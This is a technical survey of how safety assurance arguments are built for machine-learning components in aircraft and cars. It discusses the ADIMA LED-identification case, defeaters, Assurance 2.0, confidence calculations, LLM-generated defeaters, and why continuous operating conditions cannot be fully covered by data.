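### ADIMA: recognising what is plugged in

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the three properties to a component small enough to examine almost completely. On many aircraft, several systems share the same computers and sockets. ADIMA identifies the device connected to each socket from the device's electrical behaviour, so that the computer can give it a suitable task. The trial devices were LEDs in four colours. The computer passes a series of currents through an LED and records the voltages, and the shape of the resulting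 curve depends on the LED's colour.

Two networks process each curve. The first, an autoencoder, acts as an input filter. It compresses the curve to two numbers and rebuilds it from them. Because it was trained only on LED curves, it rebuilds other curves badly, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar device. If the error is small, the second network, a classifier, assigns a colour.

ADIMA could control cabin lighting at level D or emergency lighting at level A. A wrong colour in the cabin is a minor inconvenience, but if ADIMA misidentified another device as an LED and drove it as one, it could start a fire, which Luettig and colleagues class as catastrophic.

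Their argument for the emergency lighting puts much more under intent than the GE team did in 2023. Intent covers the required accuracy, the operational design domain (ODD), the distribution of the data, the training procedure and the treatment of inputs never seen in training. For correctness, they require tests on the actual aircraft hardware with real measurements, not simulations. For innocuity, they list typical causes of neural network misbehavior, such as instability, drifting data and gaps in the ODD, and provide a mitigation for each, whereas the GE team began from the failure modes in a safety assessment. A list of typical causes gives an engineer more guidance about where to look, but it is no easier to show that the list is complete.

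The argument depends mainly on the premise that the autoencoder stops everything that isn't a known LED, because the classifier cannot do this. The classifier's own test score could not have supported the argument. It classified all the LEDs in the training and validation data correctly (20 LEDs of each colour, measured 20 times), but it also assigned a colour to every motor and every empty socket, usually with a probability close to 100 per cent. On artificially aged LEDs, it was right 83.3 per cent of the time.

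The autoencoder detected the motors and the empty sockets. It was less accurate on the condition of LEDs, labelling 14 per cent of new ones as aged and 16.5 per cent of aged ones as new. Luettig and colleagues accept both figures, partly because an aged LED still lights. Reporting a dead LED as healthy is more dangerous, and the requirement for this error is a false-negative rate below 1 per cent. Their test data contained four physically broken LEDs, which is too few to show that the requirement is met. A system that missed one broken LED in ten would still detect all four about two times in three.

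Luettig and colleagues collected extra data for two operating conditions, temperature and cable length, using one LED per colour. They conclude that neither has a significant influence on the autoencoder, because its errors stayed within the same order of magnitude. This standard is loose, because the typical error is 6 × 10⁻⁵ for an intact LED and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for an aged one, less than a factor of two apart. Warmth could therefore make a new LED look aged without changing the order of magnitude. The classifier also misclassified some yellow LEDs at higher temperatures, which they leave for further inspection.

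The temperature test happened to include a green LED of a different type, whose curve resembled that of a blue LED. The classifier labeled it blue, and the autoencoder raised no alarm because the curve was ordinary. The assurance argument depended on the autoencoder detecting unfamiliar devices, but it detects only unfamiliar curves. Confusing two LEDs is harmless, but if a motor or heater produced an LED-like curve, the same failure could lead to the fire described in the safety assessment.

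Luettig and colleagues record their unsolved problems as defeaters in the argument itself. They cannot show that the ODD is complete or be sure that they have found every cause of unintended behaviour. They also have no guidance for listing the devices outside the ODD and no measure of how much test data is sufficient. These problems remain even though the component only has to distinguish four colours of LED.

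### How far a template can go

A pattern with standard premises saves work and passes on what earlier teams learned. *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* stresses that it could also help regulators compare how different applicants argue for similar technology. The paper's arguments for three aviation applications had some things in common, but differences in the technology and its use led to different strategies for demonstrating assurance.

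Two aviation networks can get their correct answers in very different ways. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have trained networks to imitate its large tables of advice. Engineers can look up the right answer for any entry in a table, so the decisive premises are that the table is safe and that the network stays close enough to it. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies assurance case patterns to this system, in preparation for a future industrial standard.

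A camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway has no such table. Its most important premise is that the images represent real approaches, and the natural evidence for that comes from flying. In a year-long project for the Federal Aviation Administration, the Swiss company Daedalean assessed such a system with flight tests as well as a review of the learning process. A template that gives every premise equal space would suit neither case well. Collecting thousands of representative encounters adds little when the table already supplies the answers. For the landing system, even a flawless review of the requirements would not show whether the images account for glare on the lens.

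ADIMA provides a more direct test, because Luettig and colleagues also compared it with the draft objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which are closer to a checklist. They set aside every objective on ethics, explainability and human factors, since no crew member interacts with the system. About a dozen others remained uncovered. Some did not apply at level D or called for plans outside the project, but one required the applicant to confirm that the ODD and the datasets were appropriate, and the team had no reliable method for doing this. They also found that the number of objectives hardly changed between levels A and D. The checklist was therefore too long in places and gave no method for answering the hardest question. The team did say that most of the objectives reflected good practice and that working through them was much like working with DO-178C.

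Daw and Holloway consider it a misconception that the Overarching Properties need to be compatible with compliance by checklist. Without a checklist, however, an applicant who invents new premises cannot know in advance whether the regulator will accept them.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of templates for Britain's defence laboratory. They distinguish two kinds of template. A template for a will is nearly finished, and the user only supplies names and amounts. A word-processor template handles routine matters and leaves the thinking to the writer. Their own templates are closer to the second kind, and they call them scaffolding. The set covers requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and later changes to the system.

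These templates differ from others because each includes defeaters as well as claims. Some defeaters are reasons to believe a claim is false, while others only remove the reason for believing it, for example by showing that the tests covered too little. Developers add claims and evidence as they answer the defeaters, so arguments that start from the same template become increasingly different. Bloomfield and colleagues presented parts of the templates to outside experts at two workshops held to find defeaters.

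This seems the better way to reuse an argument. Paterson and colleagues warn that reuse can be dangerous when the argument does not fit, and a reviewer can't easily spot a poor fit from a filled-in blank. A defeater makes a poor fit easier to spot because the developer has to answer it for the specific system. For instance, any template for an input filter should include the doubt raised by the green LED, that something foreign may produce an input that closely resembles familiar ones. The developer of a runway camera would then have to look for an equivalent, perhaps a taxiway that looks like a runway from a low angle.

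## When a set of premises is enough for the claim

With or without a template, someone has to decide whether the premises are enough for the claim. They have to judge whether the claim would follow if the premises were true, and whether the premises are true.

A step in an argument is deductive if the claim must be true whenever all the premises are true. It is inductive if the premises only make the claim likely. Suppose an inspector passes each of the twelve bolts on a bracket. "Every bolt on the bracket is good" follows deductively if the inspector's verdicts are right and the bracket has no other bolts. "The supplier's next bolt will be good" follows only inductively. An argument is valid if its steps are deductive, and sound if its premises are also true. "All networks are perfect, this is a network, so this is perfect" is valid, but it doesn't support its conclusion because the first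 premise is false.

Safety engineers use these words less consistently. Paul and colleagues (2023) call an argument valid if evidence shows that all its premises are true, but they don't require the claim to follow from those premises. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) calls an argument valid when its claims connect with no loose ends, and "deductively valid" when its steps also have no gaps.

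A set of premises is sufficient if the claim follows from it deductively. A premise is necessary to an argument if the other premises don't establish the claim on their own. The claim can still be true when a necessary premise is false. For example, an argument that every bolt is sound may depend on the premise that every bolt was inspected, but a bolt that nobody inspected can still be sound.

### A gap between the label and the pedestrian

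Gaps in an argument are easy to miss in ordinary prose. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021) found one by translating a short safety argument into logic in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*. The argument is about a network that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images.

Developers usually score such boxes by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and labelled boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This score can be a poor guide to safety. A predicted box twice as wide and twice as tall as the pedestrian it surrounds scores only 0.25, while a box of the right height that covers 80 per cent of the pedestrian's width scores 0.8. If the car treats everything outside the box as free road and keeps no safety margin, the first box is safe and the second could lead to a collision. Cheng and colleagues therefore count a detection as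 safe only if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box.

Their remedy for boxes that are too small is to enlarge them all. They measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to cover its label, and take the largest factors. In their example, these are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. A small program then stretches every box by those factors while the car is driving. The first version of their argument had two premises, E1 and E2, for the claim G1:

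```
E1  Whatever holds for the network's output on every training
    image also holds on every image in the ODD
E2  For every training image d:
        Cover( Enlarge(DNN(d)), label(d) )
G1  For every image d in the ODD:
        Cover( Enlarge(DNN(d)), pedestrian(d) )
```

DNN(d) is the box the network predicts for image d, Cover(X, Y) means X contains Y, and the ODD is the detector's operational design domain.

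The argument sounds convincing, but G1 does not follow. E2 concerns the label, which is a box that a person drew, and G1 concerns the pedestrian. If the people who labelled the images habitually cut off outstretched arms, E1 and E2 could both be true while the enlarged boxes left arms uncovered. The argument needs two more premises:

```
E3  For every training image d:
        Cover( label(d), pedestrian(d) )
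E4  If Cover(A, B) and Cover(B, C), then Cover(A, C)
```

On any training image, the enlarged box covers the label (E2) and the label covers the pedestrian (E3), so the enlarged box covers the pedestrian (E4). E1 extends this result to every image in the ODD. Cheng and colleagues confirmed this proof with PVS, a program that checks each logical step.

This argument needs E3, but G1 could be true without it, because a box stretched to nearly twice its width may cover the arm anyway. The proof does not establish any of its premises. E2 fails if the network misses even one pedestrian in the training images, since there is then no box to enlarge. Whether E1 can ever hold for continuously varying conditions is a separate problem.

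### Assurance 2.0

Few teams will translate a whole safety case into formulas. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) apply a similar discipline to arguments in ordinary language, asking for reasoning steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they explain that every inductive step contains an unstated doubt, since without one it would be deductive.

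A writer can build an assurance argument from five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another (such as a claim about the finished product with one about its design), splitting a claim into parts, calculating one value from others, and connecting a claim to evidence. Most steps also have a side-claim, a premise that closes the gap between the other premises and the claim. Logically, it is the same as any other premise. When engineers split "the system is safe" into one claim per hazard, the side-claim is that they have identified every hazard and considered hazards in combination as well as singly. An engineer who senses a gap but cannot say what would fill it adds a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leaves it unsupported as a reminder.

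Steps from evidence to a claim cannot be deductive in this way, because they lead from an observation to a statement about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask whether the evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite. One measure, which grew out of wartime codebreaking by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is:

```
log [ P(evidence, if the claim is true)
      / P(evidence, if the claim is false) ]
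```

A report that a system "passed 1,000 tests" is weak evidence of reliability if it ignores failures along the way. Almost any system will pass 1,000 tests eventually, so the report is about as likely for an unreliable system as for a reliable one, and the measure is close to zero. A run of 1,000 passes with no failures is much less likely from an unreliable system, so it is much better evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend applying the measure informally, without numbers.

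They consider an argument finished when it is indefeasible, meaning that the support is so strong, and the search for objections so thorough, that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Engineers search for objections by proposing defeaters. Undercutting defeaters attack the support for a claim, and rebutting defeaters are evidence that the claim is false.

In the 2024 scheme, an open defeater makes the claim it affects "unsupported", along with every claim that depends on it. The claim does not become false, for the same reason that uncovered arms in the labels would not make G1 false. To clear the defeater, engineers can refute it with evidence, change the system or the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt. For example, a system that tolerates two simultaneous faults might have three at once. To accept a doubt like this, engineers estimate how likely the problem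 is and how bad it would be, and record why they accept the risk.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the process with a newly installed light. The electrician argues that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order, with a side-claim that nothing else matters. A reviewer objects that any of the three might work today and fail next week. Evidence that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has evidence about how long the switch or the wiring will last. The top claim becomes unsupported, and the electrician has to rewrite it to specify how long the light should last.

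Some engineers prefer eliminative argumentation, which develops an idea that Francis Bacon put forward in 1620. They start from "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason why that could be so. They still need a premise that their list of reasons is complete.

### A failure that nobody listed

The GE team's argument for innocuity depends on such a list because it relies on the safety assessment to identify every harmful failure (C1) and on the requirements to mitigate each listed failure (C2).

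Suppose the runway network sometimes mistakes a long strip of fresh tar for the centreline, and nobody thought of this during the safety assessment. C2 is still true, because it covers only the failures on the list. The component may also satisfy every requirement, yet the aircraft steers towards the edge of the runway. The logic has no flaw, but C1 is the claim that the list is complete, so a single omission makes it false.

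The argument may also have a logical gap, because two failures can cause harm together even if each has a mitigation that works when that failure occurs alone. The argument rules this out only if the assessment treats combinations of failures as separate failures, which the side-claim about hazards in Assurance 2.0 explicitly requires.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evidence of diligent hazard analysis by a well-accepted method might support such a side-claim. By their own measure, this evidence is weak, because a diligent team that missed the tar would produce much the same records as one that missed nothing. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

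The GE team concedes as much about C1. Under Assurance 2.0, this concession would appear in the argument as a defeater, and innocuity would be unsupported until someone dealt with it. It is hard to accept as a residual doubt, because nobody can estimate the likelihood or effect of a failure that nobody has thought of. At design assurance level A, the effect could be the loss of the aircraft.

Engineers can make C1 easier to support by listing failures by their effects. In 2026, Paul and colleagues counted any network behaviour that can lead to a failure elsewhere in the system as a failure condition. This includes a wrong answer to an ordinary image unlike those in training, an error they consider normal for a network. An entry such as "wrong distance from the centreline" covers an error caused by the tar even if nobody anticipated it. But C2 becomes more demanding, because the mitigation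 now has to work whatever caused the error.

### Does deduction only move the doubt?

This trade between C1 and C2 illustrates a general objection to demanding deductive steps. Anyone can turn an inductive argument into a deductive one by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the claim". This moves the doubt from the step to the new premise without making the system any safer. The philosopher Trudy Govier coined the name "natural language deductivism" as a criticism, because she thought treating everyday arguments as proofs misrepresents them. Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the name with pride, arguing that safety cases are not everyday arguments. But they accept that their premises are only "reasonable or plausible", and that their conclusions can be no more than that.

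The pedestrian argument shows both sides of this dispute. Finding E3, the premise that labels contain the pedestrians, was useful because an engineer can check a sample of labels and have the bad ones redrawn.

In its formal version, E1 applies to every property that relates the network's output to any feature of the image, including membership in the training set. Every training image has that feature, so by E1 every image in the ODD has it too. Taken literally, E1 therefore requires the training set to contain every image the camera could take within the ODD. Cheng and colleagues call E1 an extremely strong condition, chosen to keep the example simple, and mention that a weaker version could limit the error on new images instead. With such a version, G1 could no longer guarantee that the box covers the pedestrian every time.

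Deduction is therefore most useful when engineers can check the missing premise separately. When the only premise that would close the gap is as doubtful as the claim, it seems more honest to leave the step inductive and say so, or to weaken the claim to a probability. In practice, the two camps differ less than they seem to, since Bloomfield and Rushby permit inductive steps where nothing better is available, provided the writer acknowledges the gap.

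### Putting numbers on confidence

If premises are only plausible, a regulator may want to know how plausible the claim is. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve of the many methods researchers have proposed for calculating this. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Another five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something like it, which allows some belief to remain uncommitted between a claim and its opposite. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and showed that every method could give implausible results.

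Cheng and colleagues note that an engineer who is 100 per cent confident in E1 and E2 might combine these confidences by Dempster's rule and report 100 per cent confidence in G1. But G1 does not follow without E3, so they conclude that the figure can only be an upper bound.

In reply, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only for arguments that they have already judged sound, and use simple rules. If the premises are independent, they multiply the confidence in each. Otherwise, they add up the doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. The results for an argument with twenty premises are sobering:

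| Confidence in each premise | Product, if independent | Minimum by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% |

In their 2020 paper, they also recommended adding doubts when a step is not deductive. This seems to be a mistake. An engineer could have no doubt about E1 or E2, so the total doubt about G1 would be zero, even though the labels might be wrong. Adding doubts allows for premises that depend on each other, but not for unstated premises. The later restriction to sound arguments avoids this problem, as long as the judgement of soundness is right.

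The reply also limits the role of the numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby use them to spread effort evenly across an argument and to judge how much evidence a less critical system can do without, but not to decide whether to accept a system. This use is reasonable, and in limiting the numbers to it they largely concede the critics' point about treating such a figure as the verdict. The inputs are still personal judgements. If a reviewer reads through a dataset and reports 95 per cent confidence that it is representative, there is usually no record of similar judgements to show how often that reviewer is right.

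### Generating and recording defeaters

Because indefeasibility depends on a thorough search for objections, researchers have tried using language models to widen the search. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports on 171 defeaters that GPT-4 generated for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. Three reviewers checked whether each defeater specified what was wrong, where in the argument, and why it mattered. About 52 per cent specified all three, and about 5 per cent were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models would probably do better.

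In a second study, eight practitioners used the tool on their own assurance cases and adopted about 32 per cent of its suggestions. Around 23 per cent of the defeaters came only from the people and around 30 per cent only from the model. Viger argues that an invented defeater is a tolerable error, since it creates false doubt instead of false confidence. That is true of any one defeater, but a long list of trivial objections, all with good answers, could persuade a regulator that the search had been thorough when it had missed the important one.

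Experts disagree about which defeaters are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares two reviewers' scores for the Toronto team's defeaters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. The reviewers agreed on why the cruise-control defeaters mattered in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as chance would predict.

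Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers to do the scoring, mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had agreed about. Their preferred model reached an average F1 score of 0.84 (1 is perfect) against both reviewers together, but between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer alone. On the disputed defeaters, its agreement with either reviewer about the reasons was close to chance. They regard the method as more objective than human review, but a model trained mainly on cases where the reviewers agreed cannot show which of them was right about the disputed ones. They also cite Graydon's 2025 warning that people have begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions as well as for flaws in reasoning, and that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. For example, a reviewer could check every step of the innocuity argument without thinking of the tar on the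 runway.

Teams also lose track of the defeaters they find. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater properly. Their standard card covers what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team responded, including any remaining risk. In one of their examples, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument relied on the assumption that extra sensors add reliability, but the defeater recorded on the card is that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors.

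Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were too vague to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records minor objections and leaves out serious ones to make its case look robust. A card makes a vague defeater easier to spot, but it cannot reveal objections the team chose not to record. The authors have published two detailed examples and twelve other cards, but have not yet tested with users whether the cards help reviewers find more flaws.

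## Why continuous operating conditions cannot all be covered

One defeater applies to almost every learned component: in service, it may meet a condition that its data left out. In the GE team's argument, this is a doubt about premise B2, that the qualification data are an appropriate proxy for the foreseeable operating conditions. How serious the doubt is depends on what it means to "cover" the conditions, and engineers use the word in at least three ways:

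- Exhaustive coverage means that the data include every condition.
- Coverage within a distance *e* means that every condition is no further than *e* from some sample.
- Matching the operational profile means that each kind of condition is as common in the data as it is in actual use.

*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that EASA, the European aviation regulator, treats data in its guidance as representative when they follow the distribution prescribed for the input space, and separately expects the test data to be complete across the whole ODD. A dataset can be representative without being complete, as with the stop-sign images. The GE team's correctness claim is about all foreseeable conditions, so it needs exhaustive coverage or coverage within a small distance.

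### Sampling every condition

As the battery monitor's temperature range showed, a finite dataset cannot include every value of a continuous condition. Paul and colleagues accept this in their 2026 report, writing that when conditions vary continuously, qualification data can only be "sufficiently representative". They add that if the data did capture the conditions completely, it would not matter whether the builders had seen the data, since a model that did well on them would do well everywhere.

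Computers store only finitely many input values, but even a network with a few inputs can have too many combinations to test. A 12-bit sensor has 4,096 possible readings, so engineers can easily test a network with one such input on all of them. With five such inputs, there are about 10¹⁸ combinations, which would take more than 36,000 years to test at a million per second. The runway network has 128 inputs, and if each had only 256 levels of brightness, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. The testers would also need the right answer for each one. Testing every image would still not cover every condition, because a stain on the runway and a speck on the lens can produce the same dark pixel.

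In *Continuous Argument Engineering*, Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018) conclude that nobody can deduce how a machine-learning component will behave on untested inputs. This is true if the only premises are test results. An engineer who also knows how quickly the component's outputs can change between conditions can deduce quite a lot about them.

### From a sample to the conditions around it

Let M(x) be the model's answer in condition x, and T(x) the true answer. Suppose the model's error is at most *d* at every sample. Suppose also that for each unit of distance between two conditions, the model's answer changes by at most L1 and the true answer by at most L2. Now take any condition x, and let s be the nearest sample, at most *e* away. Going from x to s changes the model's answer by at most L1 × *e* and the true answer by at most L2 × *e*, and at s the two answers differ by at most *d*. Therefore:

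```
|M(x) − T(x)|  ≤  |M(x) − M(s)| + |M(s) − T(s)| + |T(s) − T(x)|
               ≤      L1·e      +       d       +      L2·e
               =  d + (L1 + L2)·e
```

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the battery's temperature varies and the electrical readings stay fixed. A laboratory tests the network that estimates the battery's charge at fifteen temperatures, every 5 degrees from −15 to 55 °C, and finds errors of at most 1 percentage point. The network's estimate changes by at most 0.4 points per degree and the true charge by at most 0.3, so the error changes by at most 0.7 points per degree. Every temperature in the range is within 2.5 degrees of a test, so the fifteen tests limit the error to 1 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.75 points at all of the infinitely many temperatures in the range, which is within a tolerance of 3 points. If the tests were 20 degrees apart, the same calculation would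 allow an error of 8 points.

Mathematicians call a maximum rate of change like L1 or L2 a Lipschitz constant. Roboticists already use such bounds. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses the Lipschitz constant of the error itself, which is never larger than L1 + L2 and is often much smaller because the model's output and the true value tend to rise and fall together. In the paper's one-dimensional example, no point is more than 0.363 from a training sample, the largest training error is 0.116 and the constant is 0.192. The error is therefore at most 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363, or about 0.186, over the whole interval. Outside the interval, the constant may be larger and the bound may fail.

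The constants are hard to find. Engineers can work out an upper limit for L1 from the network's weights, by calculating the most that each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs and multiplying the results. This limit may be far higher than L1, but it is never lower. They can't do the same for L2, because it depends on the world. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) assumes that the model and the truth share one known constant L, so its simplest bound grows by 2L for each unit of distance from the nearest training point. It also measures how often its bounds fail when L is set too low.

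Knuth and colleagues instead estimate the constant in their bound. They sample many pairs of points, record the steepest change in the error, repeat this many times, and fit a statistical distribution to the results to predict the steepest change possible. The estimate is high enough only with a chosen probability, and even that is strictly true only as the number of pairs grows without limit. If the error has a narrow spike that none of the pairs touched, the estimate can be too low. The bound is meant to extend the test results to untested conditions, so it depends on a constant that was extrapolated from tested ones.

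In some cases, L2, the limit on how fast the true answer changes with the inputs, does not exist. A worn battery and a new one could give the same voltage, current and temperature readings while holding different fractions of their full charge. The same inputs then have two different true answers, because the answer also depends on something that is not among the inputs, and no limit on the rate of change can hold. Yes-or-no answers cause a similar problem because they change abruptly at the boundary between yes and no.

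Robots have an advantage over the runway network because they can often choose where to go. Knuth and colleagues' planner keeps a robot in the region near its training data. *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control* (2019) likewise proposes paths that stay close to the training set. An aircraft that has just touched down has to cope with whatever light and weather it finds on the runway.

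### How many samples this would take

Fifteen tests were enough for one temperature, but the number needed rises steeply with each additional input. If every input is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each range is divided into ten, one input has ten cells, two have a hundred, and *n* have 10ⁿ. The table includes the network in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), which takes 14 flight parameters at each of 25 moments half a second apart.

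| Inputs to the network | Number of inputs | Cells of side 0.1 | Longest distance inside a cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery readings at one moment | 5 | 10⁵ | 0.22 |
| Battery readings at five moments | 25 | 10²⁵ | 0.50 |
| Runway image | 128 | 10¹²⁸ | 1.13 |
| Helicopter flight parameters | 350 | 10³⁵⁰ | 1.87 |

At one sample per second, a laboratory could put a sample in each of the 10⁵ cells in 28 hours. Doing the same for 10²⁵ cells would take more than twenty million times the age of the universe. The 179,327 training images for the runway network can occupy at most about one cell in 6 × 10¹²².

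Filling every cell might still not be enough. Two runway images in the same cell can be a straight-line distance of 1.13 apart, which is more than the difference between black and white in a single pixel, so *e* in the bound would still be large. Smaller cells would reduce *e*, but halving their sides would multiply the number of cells for the battery network by more than 33 million.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, divide an ODD into cells of this kind because they consider exhaustive coverage of continuous parameters infeasible. They count a cell as covered if it contains at least one data point, and acknowledge that such coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it. An engineer still needs limits such as L1 and L2 to conclude anything about the rest of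 the cell.

### Whether real inputs fill the space

These counts may overstate how much must be covered, because most of the cells contain inputs that no sensor would produce. The possible 128-pixel images include random static, which does not look like any runway. The battery network's 25 inputs are five quantities measured five times, and the temperature rarely changes much between readings.

Ruling out impossible combinations does not by itself make coverage practical. Stefani and colleagues used the physics of aircraft encounters to remove about 60 per cent of the combinations in a collision-avoidance case with five variables. That helps when there are millions of combinations, but removing the same percentage would still leave 4 × 10²⁴ for the battery network. Coverage is practical only if the real inputs vary in just a few independent ways.

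The runway images all show the same simulated runway from the same model of aircraft. Five quantities probably account for most of the differences between them: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, its distance along the runway, the time of day and the cloud. Dividing each quantity into ten intervals gives 10⁵ cells, and the training set has more images than that. Many cells may still be empty, because the simulator recorded the images at one-second intervals as the aircraft moved, so successive images are likely to be similar.

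*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (2022) applies this idea to a network that reads images. Its bound has the same form as before, but it measures distance in the physical state of the system and the parameters of the environment, so the number of pixels no longer matters. To rescue B2 in this way, an engineer would have to know:

- every quantity that can affect the image or the right answer, and its range
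- the value of each quantity for every sample, so that the gaps between samples can be measured
- how fast the network's error can change as each quantity changes
- that images in service will depend on these quantities alone, apart from small disturbances.

A simulator can supply the values for each sample, but photographs from real landings rarely come with a measurement of how wet the concrete was. The rate of change is harder to limit because a small physical change can alter an image abruptly, such as when the runway lights come on or the aircraft rolls out of a hangar's shadow. Small disturbances such as camera noise are manageable because L1 limits their effect on the network's answer, but mud on the lens is a larger disturbance.

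If an engineer could establish all four points for the simulated runway, B2 might well be true of it. But an airline would also want the system to work on other runways, and with worn paint, standing water, rubber marks and a camera that tilts as the aircraft brakes. Each additional independent quantity multiplies the number of cells by ten, so ten more would raise it from 10⁵ to 10¹⁵. Paul and colleagues say it is still an open question how to test efficiently whether data represent a complex operating space.

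### Conditions missing from the list

The most doubtful of the four points is that the engineer knows every relevant quantity. A missing quantity can make the distance bound false without warning. Suppose the list for the runway network includes position, heading and light but not the state of the surface. A landing on a wet runway may match a training image exactly in every listed quantity. Its distance from that image is zero, so the bound on its error is *d*, but reflections from the wet surface could cause an error of any size. Adding more training images of dry runways would shrink the calculated bound without making it more reliable.

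Foreseeable conditions are defined as all *known* normal and abnormal conditions, so the definition does not close this gap. If engineers know about wet runways and the data contain none, B2 is false, and a reviewer might notice. A condition nobody has thought of is not foreseeable in this sense, so the aircraft can leave the runway even when B2 and the correctness claim are both true.

Such conditions are likely to exist wherever a system works in an open environment, one that its designers neither control nor fully understand. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) say it is uncertain whether anyone can produce a sufficiently complete model of the operational design domain (ODD) for automated driving. Engineers need such a model to judge whether their training and test data are complete. Without it, they can only check the data against a list of conditions that may be incomplete.

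ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, deals with hazards that arise without any part breaking. In the standard, "triggering conditions" are circumstances that reveal a weakness in the system. Developers search for these conditions, then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate, and finally argue that the remaining unknown conditions are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm. Burton and McDermid object that the standard does not explain how to set a numerical limit on that likelihood, and they expect some unknown conditions to remain in any complex system. They consider complicated interactions between the environment and the system the hardest to predict. For example, developers might list low sun, a wet surface and a slightly tilted camera, each harmless alone, without considering all three together.

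They recommend building systems that can withstand unforeseen events as well as foreseen ones. This seems right, but in recommending it they concede that the data premise can't support the safety claim by itself.

### What people describe and what the network responds to

Even a complete list might divide the conditions in the wrong way. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid argue that engineers describe an operating domain in terms that matter to people, such as road layout and weather, whereas a network responds to arrays of numbers. Their example is a photograph of street art on a building, which a widely used object detector labelled as a bus. A description of a road environment is unlikely to include a category for paintings that share some numerical pattern with buses.

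The distance bound has a form of the same problem because it depends on what counts as near. Two scenes that a person would describe similarly may affect the network very differently. Paul and colleagues' results for several versions of the runway network illustrate this. The table shows the combined squared error for the two outputs, where lower is better.

| Trained on | Tested on afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
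|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A written description might treat afternoon, morning, overcast and night as four equal conditions. For the network trained on afternoons, overcast light made no difference, while night made the error 21 times as large. The version trained on all four conditions still had more than four times as much error at night as in the afternoon. Its training set had slightly more images of night than of any other condition, so image counts alone would have suggested that all four were equally well covered.

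More night images might not help much, because the version trained only on night images did even worse at night than the version trained on all the images. Preprocessing may be the cause. It reduces each block of 256 pixels to the average of its 16 brightest, which may leave too little information in night images.

Ryan and McDermid warn that refining the human description and collecting more data will "at best" fill a few more holes, and may create false confidence. They propose examining the trained model itself to find out where it works, then looking for ways the rest of the system could make up for the gaps. They would retrain the model only when a gap is dangerous and nothing else can deal with it, partly because retraining may change the model's domain and force engineers to repeat the analysis.

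The proposal would direct effort towards the model's actual weaknesses, instead of assuming that fog impairs the model because it impairs people. But Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible it is, and they report no trial. Finding those weaknesses also means searching the same space of inputs that was too large for the test data to cover, so the search can miss some of them too. A description in human terms is still necessary, because a regulator has to know where the aircraft may land, and pilots can't act on a limit expressed in pixel values.

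### Narrowing the stated conditions

If there are too many operating conditions to cover, the applicant can limit the claim to some of them. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) raised this possibility when it asked how an applicant could show that a system with machine learning works in all foreseeable conditions, noting that these "may need to be bounded". Paul and colleagues expect the foreseeable conditions to be unbounded for most practical purposes. An unbounded range is harder to cover than a bounded continuous one, because no finite set of samples can come within a fixed distance of every point in it.

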